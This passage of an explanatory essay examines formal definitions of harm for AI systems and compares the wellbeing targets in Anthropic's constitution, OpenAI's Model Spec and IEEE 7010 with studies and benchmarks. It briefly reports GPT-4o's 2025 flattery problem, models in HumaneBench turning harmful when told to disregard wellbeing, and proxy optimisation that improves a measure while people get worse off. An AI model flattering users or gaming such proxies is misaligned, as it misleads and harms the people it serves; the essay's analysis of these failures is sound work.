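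To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm and have the system maximise *U* − λ*h*, which they call the harm-penalised utility. The number λ is the system's harm aversion. If λ is 2, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6.

A large λ can also lead a system to withhold a treatment that would reduce deaths, though this example doesn't show it. Suppose treatment 2 is the only one available. Giving it scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and withholding it scores 0.5, so a system with λ above 3 would withhold it. Fifty patients in a hundred would then die instead of twenty, although the system would have harmed none of them. This matters in practice because Richens and colleagues consider fairly large values appropriate in medicine and try λ = 100 in their experiment.

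### A drug dose and a theorem

In that experiment, Richens and colleagues used a statistical model, built from randomised trials, to predict how much a daily dose of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole reduces symptoms and how much this varies between patients. They measured harm relative to taking no drug. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, while a system with λ = 100 would choose 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose from 19.3 mg could remove half of the expected harm while reducing the average benefit by 0.2%, or 90% of the harm while reducing the benefit by 2%.

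These are calculations from a model, and no patient received a different dose because of them. "Harm" here means only that someone's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug, so side effects don't count. Still, the pattern is a good reason for a developer to check who is made worse off by a system's advice, as well as the average gain.

Richens and colleagues prove that simpler fixes, such as training the system to treat deaths on treatment 2 as worse than deaths on treatment 1, can't produce the same caution in general. Such fixes use what they call a "factual" objective, which depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, and not on what would have happened otherwise. Standard machine learning uses factual objectives, including ones learned from human feedback. The theorem assumes that, for the default and two other actions, the best outcome of each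 is better for the user than the worst outcome of any other. Then, for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the system do needless harm, meaning that it will choose an action although another would be at least as good for the user on average and do less expected harm. Retraining the system under the new conditions doesn't help. A system that maximises the harm-penalised utility never does needless harm.

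For example, a developer might penalise variable outcomes. In the original aripiprazole model, this also leads to lower, less harmful doses. But if untreated patients' symptoms varied widely and higher doses reduced that variation, the same objective would lead to a dose with less benefit and more harm than the dose with the best average effect.

The theorem shows that such a change exists for every factual objective, but not that it is likely or that the harm would be large. Measuring harm properly doesn't make a system cautious either. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment, which is expected to return $100 but could easily lose money. The assistant can make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or multiply the investment by up to twenty. With λ above about 12, it makes the trade. With λ = 10, it multiplies the investment by twenty, so if Alice would have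 lost $100, she loses $2,000.

### What watching a system can't reveal

The guarantee for harm-penalised utility also assumes that the developer knows the right causal model. Trials can't fully establish that model, because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 assumes that allergic patients are as likely as anyone else to recover untreated. If the allergy affected only patients who would have died anyway, the treatment would harm nobody. If it affected only those who would have recovered, the expected harm would be 0.2. The death rates would be the same in all three cases, and those rates alone are consistent with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment.

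*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a similar result about the harm that an AI system itself expects to do. The paper assumes that the system acts as if it had an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the setting where people observe it. Under these assumptions, the system's observed behaviour and the outcomes put limits on the harm it expects from a decision, but usually don't determine the amount. If a system gave treatment 2, an observer couldn't tell from the survival figures whether it expected to harm nobody or one patient in five.

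The bereaved woman's assistant raises the same difficulty. A developer with a million conversations and the users' sleep records would know how people slept after talking to the assistant. Randomly giving some users a version that only writes letters would show the average effect. But if the average were zero, the assistant might have made no difference to anyone, or it might have helped half of its users and hurt the other half.

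### A default utility instead of a default action

Later in 2022 a rival definition appeared. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, say that an event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for her than a default utility, a reference level that comes with the model.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

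The words "rather than" make the causation contrastive. Beckers and colleagues also use a more elaborate test of causation than asking what would have happened otherwise. Their test lets us hold some facts as they actually were while changing the event. In the preemption case, the cannonball didn't kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

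Preemption could easily matter for consumer software. Suppose the assistant keeps the woman talking until two in the morning, and that a video app would otherwise have kept her up just as late. By the simple comparison, the assistant did no harm. If she had watched videos instead, the app's developer could have made the same defense. By Beckers and colleagues' definition, the conversation caused her short night and may have harmed her.

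Richens and colleagues can also count this as harm, by ignoring the conversation's effect on her use of the app. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to ignore gives a modeller too much freedom to get the verdict they want. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' own test is too permissive, and describe an officer who could try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had tried to rescue him. But the first sharpshooter didn't fire, and if one holds that fact fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. Beckers and colleagues' definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier. This is a strong counterexample, because holding a fact fixed is the same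 step that gave the right answer about Batman.

Whether an act harms someone or merely fails to benefit him depends mostly on the default utility. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is life without them. If he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, the default would be higher, and Batman would harm him by keeping the clubs. Beckers and colleagues add the case of a waiter who gets no tip and is worse off than he would have been with one. In the United States, where he depends on tips, it is natural to say that the customer harmed him, but in much of Europe it isn't. The causal story and the utilities are the same in both places, so the difference comes from the default.

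They consider it a strength of their definition that people can disagree about the default. Two people who argue over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may agree on all the facts, and the definition shows that they differ about the default. People can also disagree about the alternatives. In one example, a self-driving car swerves into a fence, injuring its passenger Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car within eight seconds. The manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to take over, so the car never alerted him. Bob says he could have avoided both obstacles if it had. His complaint succeeds only if "alert Bob" belongs on the list of alternatives.

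This is an advantage in a courtroom or a design meeting, where people can argue about the default before anyone acts on it. It is less useful once the software is running, because someone will have already entered a number. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and know of no published guidance on what makes one reasonable. The dispute over concepts of health is the closest thing to such guidance, although that dispute was about disease.

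### Three defaults for one evening

In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, the same team measure the amount of harm. If the event caused the outcome, the harm is

max{0, min(default utility, utility of the alternative) − utility of the outcome}

and if there are several alternatives, one uses the largest result.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how well off the bereaved woman is at the end of an evening. The assistant's reply leaves her at 5. Another reply it could have given would have left her at 7.

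| Default utility | Where it comes from | Calculation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The average for the whole population | min(6, 7) − 5 | 1 |
| 4 | The average among recently bereaved people | min(4, 7) − 5 = −1 | 0 |
| 7 | What she needs for her own goals | min(7, 7) − 5 | 2 |

The reply, the woman and the evening are the same in each row. The first default is like Boorse's statistical norm, though he would deny that falling below a norm is itself harmful. Choosing between the first and the second raises Kingma's problem of the reference class. The third resembles Nordenfelt's vital goals. A developer could take a fourth default from the standards of the woman's culture, which Wakefield uses to judge harm. Somebody has to take a side in the debate about health before the calculation can start, so the formula doesn't replace that debate.

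Under the formula, the assistant isn't responsible for the part of the woman's loss that no reply could have restored. If she was at 9 before her husband died and the developer used 9 as the default, the harm would be min(9, 7) − 5 = 2, the same as with a default of 7. But with any default of 7 or more, the assistant harms her whenever it gives less than the best available reply, which is a very strict standard. A default of 4 is too lenient, because the assistant could leave her at 4 every evening, knowing that a different reply would take her to 7, without ever counting as harming her.

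With a default action, none of these three numbers would matter. If the default is to write the letter and say nothing else, the developer has to estimate how her evening would then have gone. If she would have phoned her sister and reached 7, the longer reply did 2 points of harm. If she would have brooded and sunk to 3, it did 2 points of good. This seems a better measure of the assistant's own effect, and it needs no comparison with other mourners. But it depends on estimating an evening that never happened, and someone still has to choose the default. The default could reasonably be writing only the letter, staying silent, replying as last year's version did or doing what a good grief counsellor would do, and the choice could change whether the reply counts as harmful.

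The formula also can't count the default action as harmful, because it compares that action with itself. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the usual medicine to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default is the usual medicine, the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that zero here means only "no worse than itself", and that anyone who wants to know whether the medicine hurt the patient should compare it with no treatment. That is a good answer for someone investigating a single case, but a developer who writes one default into a product can't change it for each question. If the default is to give a helpline number to everyone who mentions feeling low, the system can never count doing so as harmful, even if it upsets many users.

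Beckers and colleagues also allow the default to be a range. Guests at a child's birthday party might be expected to spend between $15 and $20 on a present. A present under $15 then harms the child, one over $20 benefits her, and one in between does neither. A developer who couldn't decide between 4 and 6 could use the range from 4 to 6, and the woman's 5 would be neither a harm nor a benefit. This is more honest than pretending to know the right number. But harm starts only below the lower end, so whoever sets that end still decides what the assistant may do to the woman.

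### Expected harm across many people

Beckers and colleagues also recalculate the harm from the two treatments. They use being cured as the default utility, since effective treatments exist, and compare each treatment with every alternative, not just with no treatment. Treatment 2 now harms all 20% of patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway, just as the heart attack harmed Batman. Treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients (0.2 × 0.8) who die on it but would have survived on treatment 2.

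They object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. With their own default, the same doctor's harm is 0.5 × 0.92 = 46%, because half of the patients die and one treatment or the other would have saved 92% of those. Richens and colleagues think treatment 1 harms nobody, because it never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment would. In their view, it just benefits some patients less than treatment 2. Doctors do usually describe a drug's risks this way, but a hospital that measured harm only this way would never count its own neglect as harm.

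The choice of default can also reverse a decision. In another of their examples, a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would cure her completely but carries a small risk of death, say 1%. If the default is full health, keeping her on the medicine does about 0.5 of harm and surgery does almost none. If she has got used to the medicine, so that the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm, and a system that only minimised harm would refuse an operation with a 99% chance of a complete cure. Beckers and colleagues present this as sensible caution about risking a state that is good enough. That's fair if the patient feels this way herself. But a system that inferred her preference from how well she was coping would be treating her adaptation as a reason not to help her, which Lalumera warned doctors against.

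An action that is better on average can also be worse for some people. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions at each step in a series of decisions and defines a "harm rate", the share of people for whom the action with the better average gives a worse result. If a bedtime reminder gave 70% of users an extra hour of sleep and the other 30% an hour less, it would add 24 minutes on average and have a harm rate of 30%. An assistant that people use every day makes such choices repeatedly, so a developer would also need to check whether the same people end up worse off each time.

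Beckers and colleagues doubt that adding up expected harms always gives the right answer. In their example, driving at 80% of the speed limit would reduce the chance of a fatal accident on a trip from one in a million to one in two million, yet most people prefer the faster car even when they know this. A weighting function that treats very small probabilities as zero can match such preferences. It describes how people behave, but it would be dangerous to build into a popular assistant. If the assistant's advice gave each of a billion people a one-in-a-million risk of death, about a thousand would die, and a system that rounded the risk to zero would leave those deaths out of its calculation.

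Another proposal in the same paper seems more useful. The developer lists in advance the groups that a policy must not burden unfairly, and adds a penalty if the average harm to any of them exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. If bereaved people are on the list, cheerful bedtime tips could fail for hurting them even though most users liked the tips. But the penalty doesn't protect groups that nobody thought to list.

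### "Normal" utility in a safety specification

Some researchers want to prove mathematically that an AI system will not cause harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that such a system should have three parts: a world model that describes how its actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification, or at least that the chance of a violation is limited. Halpern is a co-author of the paper, and an appendix suggests using the definition with a default utility to write harm into the specification, where the default is the "expected or 'normal' utility in the given scenario".

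"Expected" and "normal" can give different defaults. If a landlord has cut off the heating in a flat, the tenant's expected utility is low, so an assistant that left her there would do no harm by that default. If "normal" means what people generally regard as normal, it probably includes a warm flat, since people use the word to mean a mix of the average and the ideal. A developer also has to decide how narrowly to define the "given scenario". The bereaved woman's default could be 4 or 6 depending on whether the scenario is "a woman of her age" or "a woman who has just lost her husband".

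A proof would make the choice of default more important, because people may trust a certificate of safety without checking the default it relies on. A verifier could correctly prove that an assistant never harms mourners relative to a default of 4, even if the assistant leaves every one of them at 4.

Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point, and say that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly". Even the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, since whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about a person's life. Something easier to measure, such as hours of sleep, could stand in for harm, but a system that optimises this measure may find ways to improve it while people get worse off.

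*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a newer proposal, sets a default action instead of defining harm. The designer names a harmful event, and a guardrail estimates how much giving an answer would change the odds of that event, compared with withholding the answer. The paper states that this assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Silence is probably safe when someone asks how to make a poison, but it would be a terrible default if the bereaved woman wrote that she wanted to die.

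### Objections to any baseline

Some philosophers reject comparisons. Elizabeth Harman proposed in 2009 that one harms a person by causing her pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. This needs no default, but the list includes "disease" and "disability", so the disputes about health still matter. If Boorse is right that a tiny red dot on the skin is a disease, then causing one is a harm. Elizabeth Barnes would object to including disability. Richens and colleagues add that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms the winner without leaving them in a bad state.

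Another objection is that comparisons of harm can go in a circle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three tuberculosis treatments where B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. To see how this can happen, suppose mourners fall into three equal groups and an assistant can write just the letter, add sleep tips, or ask how the person is coping. Each number measures how well off a reply leaves a group.

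| | Letter only | Sleep tips | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second group | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third group | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two thirds of people are worse off with sleep tips than with the letter alone. Two thirds are also worse off with asking than with sleep tips, and two thirds are worse off with the letter alone than with asking. Whichever reply the assistant gives, most people could complain that a particular alternative would have been better for them.

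This circle depends on counting people while ignoring how much each one loses. Measuring every reply against the same default would also break it, because each reply would then have one score. The ranking would, however, depend on which default the developer picked. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to avoid counterfactuals and rank treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce a circle. In the invented case, all three replies average 2, so the assistant could give any of them.

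On their approach, treatments 1 and 2 are equally good. Richens and colleagues regard this as a mistake, but it isn't obvious that it is. A patient has a 20% chance of dying on either treatment, so if she cares only about surviving, she has no reason to prefer treatment 1. The difference matters more to the doctor, who would sometimes kill a patient with treatment 2 who would otherwise have recovered. Statisticians have a similar dispute about precision medicine, which fits treatments to individual patients. As Beckers and colleagues describe it, Dawid and Senn would treat whenever the average effect is positive, while Mueller and Pearl would give extra weight to the chance of making a patient worse. A penalty on harm can worsen the user's prospects, so an AI developer has to decide whether "avoid harm" is there to protect the user's interests or to limit what the system is responsible for.

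Bradley, who devised the cannonball case, concluded in 2012 that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with more coherent ones. A developer could follow this advice by leaving "harm" out of the target and writing down each comparison separately. For the bereaved woman's assistant, one rule might be that users who get the full version should sleep no worse on average than users who get only the letter. Another might be that the assistant never keeps a conversation going after a user says she is tired. Both rules are easier to test than "avoid harm". The first still contains a default action, but readers can see what it is and object to it.

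## Checking the wellbeing targets now in use

Two of the largest AI developers publish their wellbeing targets, so readers can already object to them. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution", and OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, publishes a standard for assessing how AI systems affect wellbeing. We can check whether each document specifies the five things that "support the user's wellbeing" leaves open: what the good is, which comparison group to use, where the cut-off lies, whose values count, and what to compare the system's own effect against.

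### Anthropic's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list five things Claude should attend to when it helps a user: the user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards for a reply, autonomy and wellbeing. On wellbeing, they want Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as immediate interests, without being paternalistic. In their example, a user says that his boss will fire him unless he fixes some code. Claude might notice the stress and "consider whether to address it".

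This example is very close to the case of the bereaved woman, but it doesn't settle what Claude should do about her bad nights. Askell and colleagues deliberately leave such decisions open because they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They worry that if they trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about helping. That is a conjecture about training, but it is a sensible reason not to give every sad user a helpline number. Askell and colleagues accept that judgment is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. An auditor who read Claude's reply to the widow would struggle to tell whether it had followed the constitution, because the text permits both mentioning her sleep and ignoring it.

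They don't define flourishing either, but they give examples of what helps and hurts it. They describe flattery, manipulation, isolation and "enabling unhealthy patterns" as corrosive, and honesty, genuine connection and support for a person's growth as signs of real care. This is roughly an objective list. They also say people should leave a conversation "feeling better off", which is closer to a hedonic standard. The two standards can conflict even in a letter to a bank. If the woman believes she can use her husband's account next week but the bank will freeze it for months, an honest reply will make her feel worse.

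The constitution's passages on wellbeing give no comparison group and no cut-off. Claude is to judge each person individually, so it has no reason to treat 4.8 hours of sleep as abnormal merely because other women sleep longer. But it also has no standard for how much stress or sleeplessness is enough to mention.

The test for acceptable reliance on Claude is whether the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and then Claude can just hand it over. The case is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. If a person depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other support too.

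Suppose the widow starts writing to Claude every night instead of phoning her sister. She might endorse this in the first month, when she doesn't want to wake anyone, and regret it a year later, when her sister has stopped calling. The test doesn't specify which of these reflections counts. Claude also usually has to guess what she would conclude, because she hasn't reflected yet. And a year of nightly conversations might change what she endorses. Asking her now and then would help, especially if someone other than Claude asked.

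### Whose accumulated wisdom?

Under its constitution, Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life, so that it serves people's long-term wellbeing without imposing a view of what is good for them. This is the constitution's most direct answer to whose values count. A critic could object that the wisdom a language model has absorbed comes disproportionately from Western, individualist societies.

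The best evidence for this criticism comes from two 2023 studies, which tested models older than the 2026 constitution. In *Which Humans?*, Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared answers from OpenAI's GPT with those that people in many countries had given to the World Values Survey. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. A similar study by Anthropic researchers, led by Esin Durmus, found that their model's default answers were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked to take another country's perspective, the model gave answers closer to that country's, but sometimes relied on stereotypes.

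The constitution's wording also gives such critics some support. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview", and list paternalism among the things that "we" find disrespectful. A widow whose family expects her to mourn at home for forty days might ask Claude for help explaining this to her employer. An assistant with an individualist idea of purview might ask whether she really wants to stay at home, a question she may find stranger than the custom.

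Anthropic could fairly reply that the constitution tells Claude not to impose its own notion of the good, so Claude should help this widow follow her family's custom and should equally help another who wants to go back to work after a week. A rule that let families decide would fail the second widow badly. Honesty and close relationships are also valued far beyond the West. But the critics could accept this defense of what the constitution asks for and still doubt that Claude knows what counts as a kind remark to a widow in Lagos or Hanoi. A developer could test this by giving Claude ten versions of the same conversation, each with a different country's mourning customs, and having bereaved people from each country rate the replies.

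*‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) profiles the ethicists who work on Claude's values, and its title quotes one of them. If that ethicist is right, the accumulated wisdom can't be evidence of a correct view of a good life, and it matters even more whose wisdom it is.

Besides users and tradition, operators also have authority, because Anthropic lets these businesses, which build products on Claude, restrict what it does. Askell and colleagues give "Don't discuss emotionally difficult topics with people, even if requested" as an example of an instruction that Claude should simply follow, because it has a plausible business reason and little potential for harm. Operators can't remove certain protections, such as a referral to emergency services when someone's life is at risk. Within those limits, if the widow's bank runs the assistant, the bank decides whether the assistant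 asks how she is coping. That may be right for a bank, but it means that Claude attends to her flourishing only by default, and a third party can change that default without telling her.

The constitution rules out one answer to the last of the five choices, the baseline for comparison, but doesn't supply another. Askell and colleagues write that being unhelpful is never "trivially 'safe'", so Claude can't treat silence as harmless. But "feeling better off" doesn't specify better off than what. Most mourners recover, so if it means better off than before the conversation, Claude would get credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway.

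### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Wellbeing is not one of them. Agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. So the main good here is what a person can do, as in Whitbeck's account of health, more than how she feels.

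*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI made the change because models need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The widow's remark about her sleep is one of those situations.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the most relevant passage. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use when its users failed to anticipate something, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI therefore wants GPT to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. If a user is about to send an angry email that she may regret, GPT can point this out, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

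This is more careful than Anthropic's test of reliance, because the user has to do the reflecting herself. GPT may ask the widow whether she wants to talk about her nights, but it isn't allowed to start on the subject because it has concluded that she would want to on reflection. The weakness is that asking is also an intrusion, and OpenAI's only limit on it is "when appropriate".

Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new version's examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI cut back its guidance on loving humanity as if that guidance were a matter of style. The first complaint matters more for a wellbeing target, because nearly everyone agrees about the angry email but hardly anyone could use that example to decide what to do about 4.8 hours of sleep.

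In the previous version, from OpenAI (2025), the assistant was to assume by default that a user's long-term goals include "learning, self-improvement, and truth-seeking". If a conversation seemed to conflict with the user's broader goals, the assistant was to mention this briefly and then respect the user's decision. These are reasonable guesses about someone who asks for feedback on an essay, but a widow dealing with a bank may just want the account closed. Under the same version, the assistant was also to default to inaction if two of its most basic principles conflicted. Inaction is then a default action in the sense used in formulas for harm, and the rule differs sharply from Anthropic's warning that unhelpfulness isn't automatically safe.

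As for whose values count, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's new rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

### Teenagers as a reference class

OpenAI chooses a comparison group in one place, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), which added principles for users aged 13 to 17 on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. Under these principles, the model should put a teenager's safety ahead of conflicting goals and encourage support from people offline. A 17-year-old boy whose father has died should therefore hear more about talking to a relative or a teacher than the widow would.

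Boorse also divided people into classes by age. OpenAI has a better reason for doing so than medical custom, since it appeals to developmental science. But the boy's default will change when he turns eighteen, even if his grief is the same. OpenAI also can't always tell who is under 18. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, since August 2026 the company has moved users into a separate version of ChatGPT if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. A young widow could get replies meant for a minor because the system misjudged her age from how she writes.

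Putting teenagers in a separate class with extra protection does not guarantee that they are safe. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested the new version and found that it failed in five key areas. The group was applying its own idea of what teenagers need, so its verdict and OpenAI's principles rest on two expert standards. When these standards conflict, citing the teenagers' age cannot settle which is right.

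### IEEE 7010

The third document, IEEE 7010 (2020), gives developers a procedure to follow and does not cover the system's replies. It recommends that a developer first analyse who will use the system and whom else it will affect, consulting those people along the way. The developer then chooses wellbeing indicators, collects data on them, uses the data to improve the system, and repeats the process. The indicators come from twelve domains, including feelings, life satisfaction, health, work, community, culture, government and the environment.

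This standard gives the most complete answer to which good to track, and is the only one that would show both changes if the widow slept better but saw less of her sister. It doesn't specify how to weigh a gain in one good against a loss in another, so a developer who finds that health rose and community fell still doesn't know whether to release the product. It also sets no general cut-off for an acceptable result.

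| Choice | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | IEEE 7010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which good? | Long-term flourishing, which it leaves undefined | The ability to understand, choose and act, plus care | Indicators from twelve domains |
| Compared with whom? | No stated group | No stated group for adults; separate principles for ages 13 to 17 | Whichever population the chosen indicators cover |
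| Where is the cut-off? | Claude's judgment | GPT's judgment | The developer's decision |
| Whose values? | The user's, within limits that Anthropic and operators set | The user's, within limits that OpenAI and developers set | The developer's, after consulting the people affected |
| Effect compared with what? | Unclear: people should feel "better off" | Unclear: foreseeable consequences | The same indicators at an earlier time |

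The last row is the weakest for all three. Even IEEE's comparison over time would attribute to an assistant a drop in wellbeing caused by a recession, or a rise caused by a sunny spring. Only a control group could separate the assistant's effect from the effects of other events.

### Whether models follow the documents

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, as Constantin and Newsroom America both report. The best-known failure came in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the Model Spec explicitly discouraged such flattery at the time, and that OpenAI linked the problem to changes meant to take better account of user feedback. So a measure of what pleased people had influenced training more than the written rule did. A developer who measured wellbeing by asking users how they felt straight after a conversation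 would risk the same problem.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of tests for such gaps. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe the tests as measuring how well models follow the Spec. Developers need tests like these, but a perfect score would show only that GPT followed the Spec. Finding out whether anyone's life went better as a result requires data about people.

### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies

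The best-known data come from two linked studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released in March 2025. One was a trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, in which Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

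Voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence more than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but somewhat less dependent on the chatbot. In every group, people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study.

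The last finding received the most attention but is the hardest to interpret. Fang and colleagues assigned the version and the topic at random, but they let people choose how long to spend. Heavy use may make people lonely, and people who are becoming lonely may also turn to a chatbot.

The baseline in this trial is another version of ChatGPT, and no group went without a chatbot. The trial can therefore show that one kind of chatbot leaves people lonelier than another, but not whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier than not using one. If loneliness fell in all nine groups, the cause might be ChatGPT or four weeks of filling in questionnaires.

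The trial was also too small to rule out effects that would matter at the scale of these products. With about 327 people using each version, a simple comparison of final scores between two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, though adjusting for starting scores would improve this somewhat. The trial could easily miss an effect half that size, yet if such an effect made hundreds of millions of users slightly lonelier, many thousands would become seriously lonely.

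In the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Jason Phang and colleagues used software to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy use was associated with more self-reported dependence. Because the comparison group is other ChatGPT users, this method can identify people who differ from the rest, but it would miss the harm if the product had made all its users a little lonelier.

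### Benchmarks for flourishing

Trials are slow, so some organisations score models' replies directly. For the Flourishing AI Benchmark, Elizabeth Hilliard and colleagues (2025) put 1,229 questions to 28 models. Other language models graded the answers against rubrics for seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, financial stability and faith. The best models scored 72 out of 100, and none did acceptably well on every dimension. Scores were lowest on faith, character and meaning. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the method now matters more than the scores.

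The benchmark comes from Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organisations. Its first six dimensions closely follow a questionnaire by the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, and it adds faith as a seventh. Its baseline is an expert rubric. The rubric contains no population norm, and nobody who received the advice reported how it turned out.

The scoring makes this addition important. Hilliard and colleagues combine the dimensions with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Suppose a model scores 80 on six dimensions and 35 on faith. Its overall score is (80⁶ × 35)^(1/7), or about 71.1. Raising the faith score by ten points would add 2.6 points, while raising any other dimension by ten would add only 1.2. A developer who wanted a better result would therefore work on the faith score first. Many religious users would welcome that, and some secular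 ones would find it presumptuous. The geometric mean is defensible, since a life with money and no friends isn't balanced, but it still amounts to a theory of the good life in which no strength fully makes up for a serious lack.

The widow might prefer a plain letter to the bank, but if a grader uses any such rubric to score how well a reply supports her relationships and sense of meaning, that letter will tend to score badly and one that ends with a paragraph on grief will tend to score well.

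Another benchmark from 2025, HumaneBench, tests how easily instructions can override a wellbeing target. It runs 800 scenarios under three conditions, with models given no special instruction, told to prioritise the user's wellbeing, or told to disregard it. Models improved under the second condition, and most became actively harmful under the third. These results matter because operators can write such instructions. AI graders again score the responses against the benchmark's own principles, so the scores measure conduct towards an imagined user.

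### How OpenAI counts mental health emergencies

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of a crisis. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so roughly 560,000 people were in the first category and 1.2 million were in each of the other two. Some people may be in more than one category.

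OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. The base-rate problem that Boorse described for medical tests explains why. If a detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand unaffected users as possibly psychotic, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms among 800 million people, more than the published estimate. OpenAI's method must have a lower false-alarm rate than this if the estimate is roughly right, but readers can't tell how much lower.

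The three categories also rest on different ideas of what is abnormal. Signs of psychosis and mania suggest that something in the mind has failed, so this category resembles a test of dysfunction. Suicidal planning counts because of the danger, whether or not a disorder causes it. OpenAI counts emotional reliance as concerning when the attachment seems exclusive and seems to come at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is a test of harm, and there is no established diagnosis to support it and no norm for how attached people usually become to software.

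If the widow who writes to ChatGPT every night has stopped phoning her sister, she may count as over-reliant. If her sister is asleep at that hour, the same messages are probably harmless. Her conversations might not show which is true, and low mood alone doesn't put her in any of the three categories. The published rates therefore count apparent emergencies and can't measure how well users are doing. They also can't show whether ChatGPT causes any of these states, because OpenAI gave no rates for similar people who don't use it.

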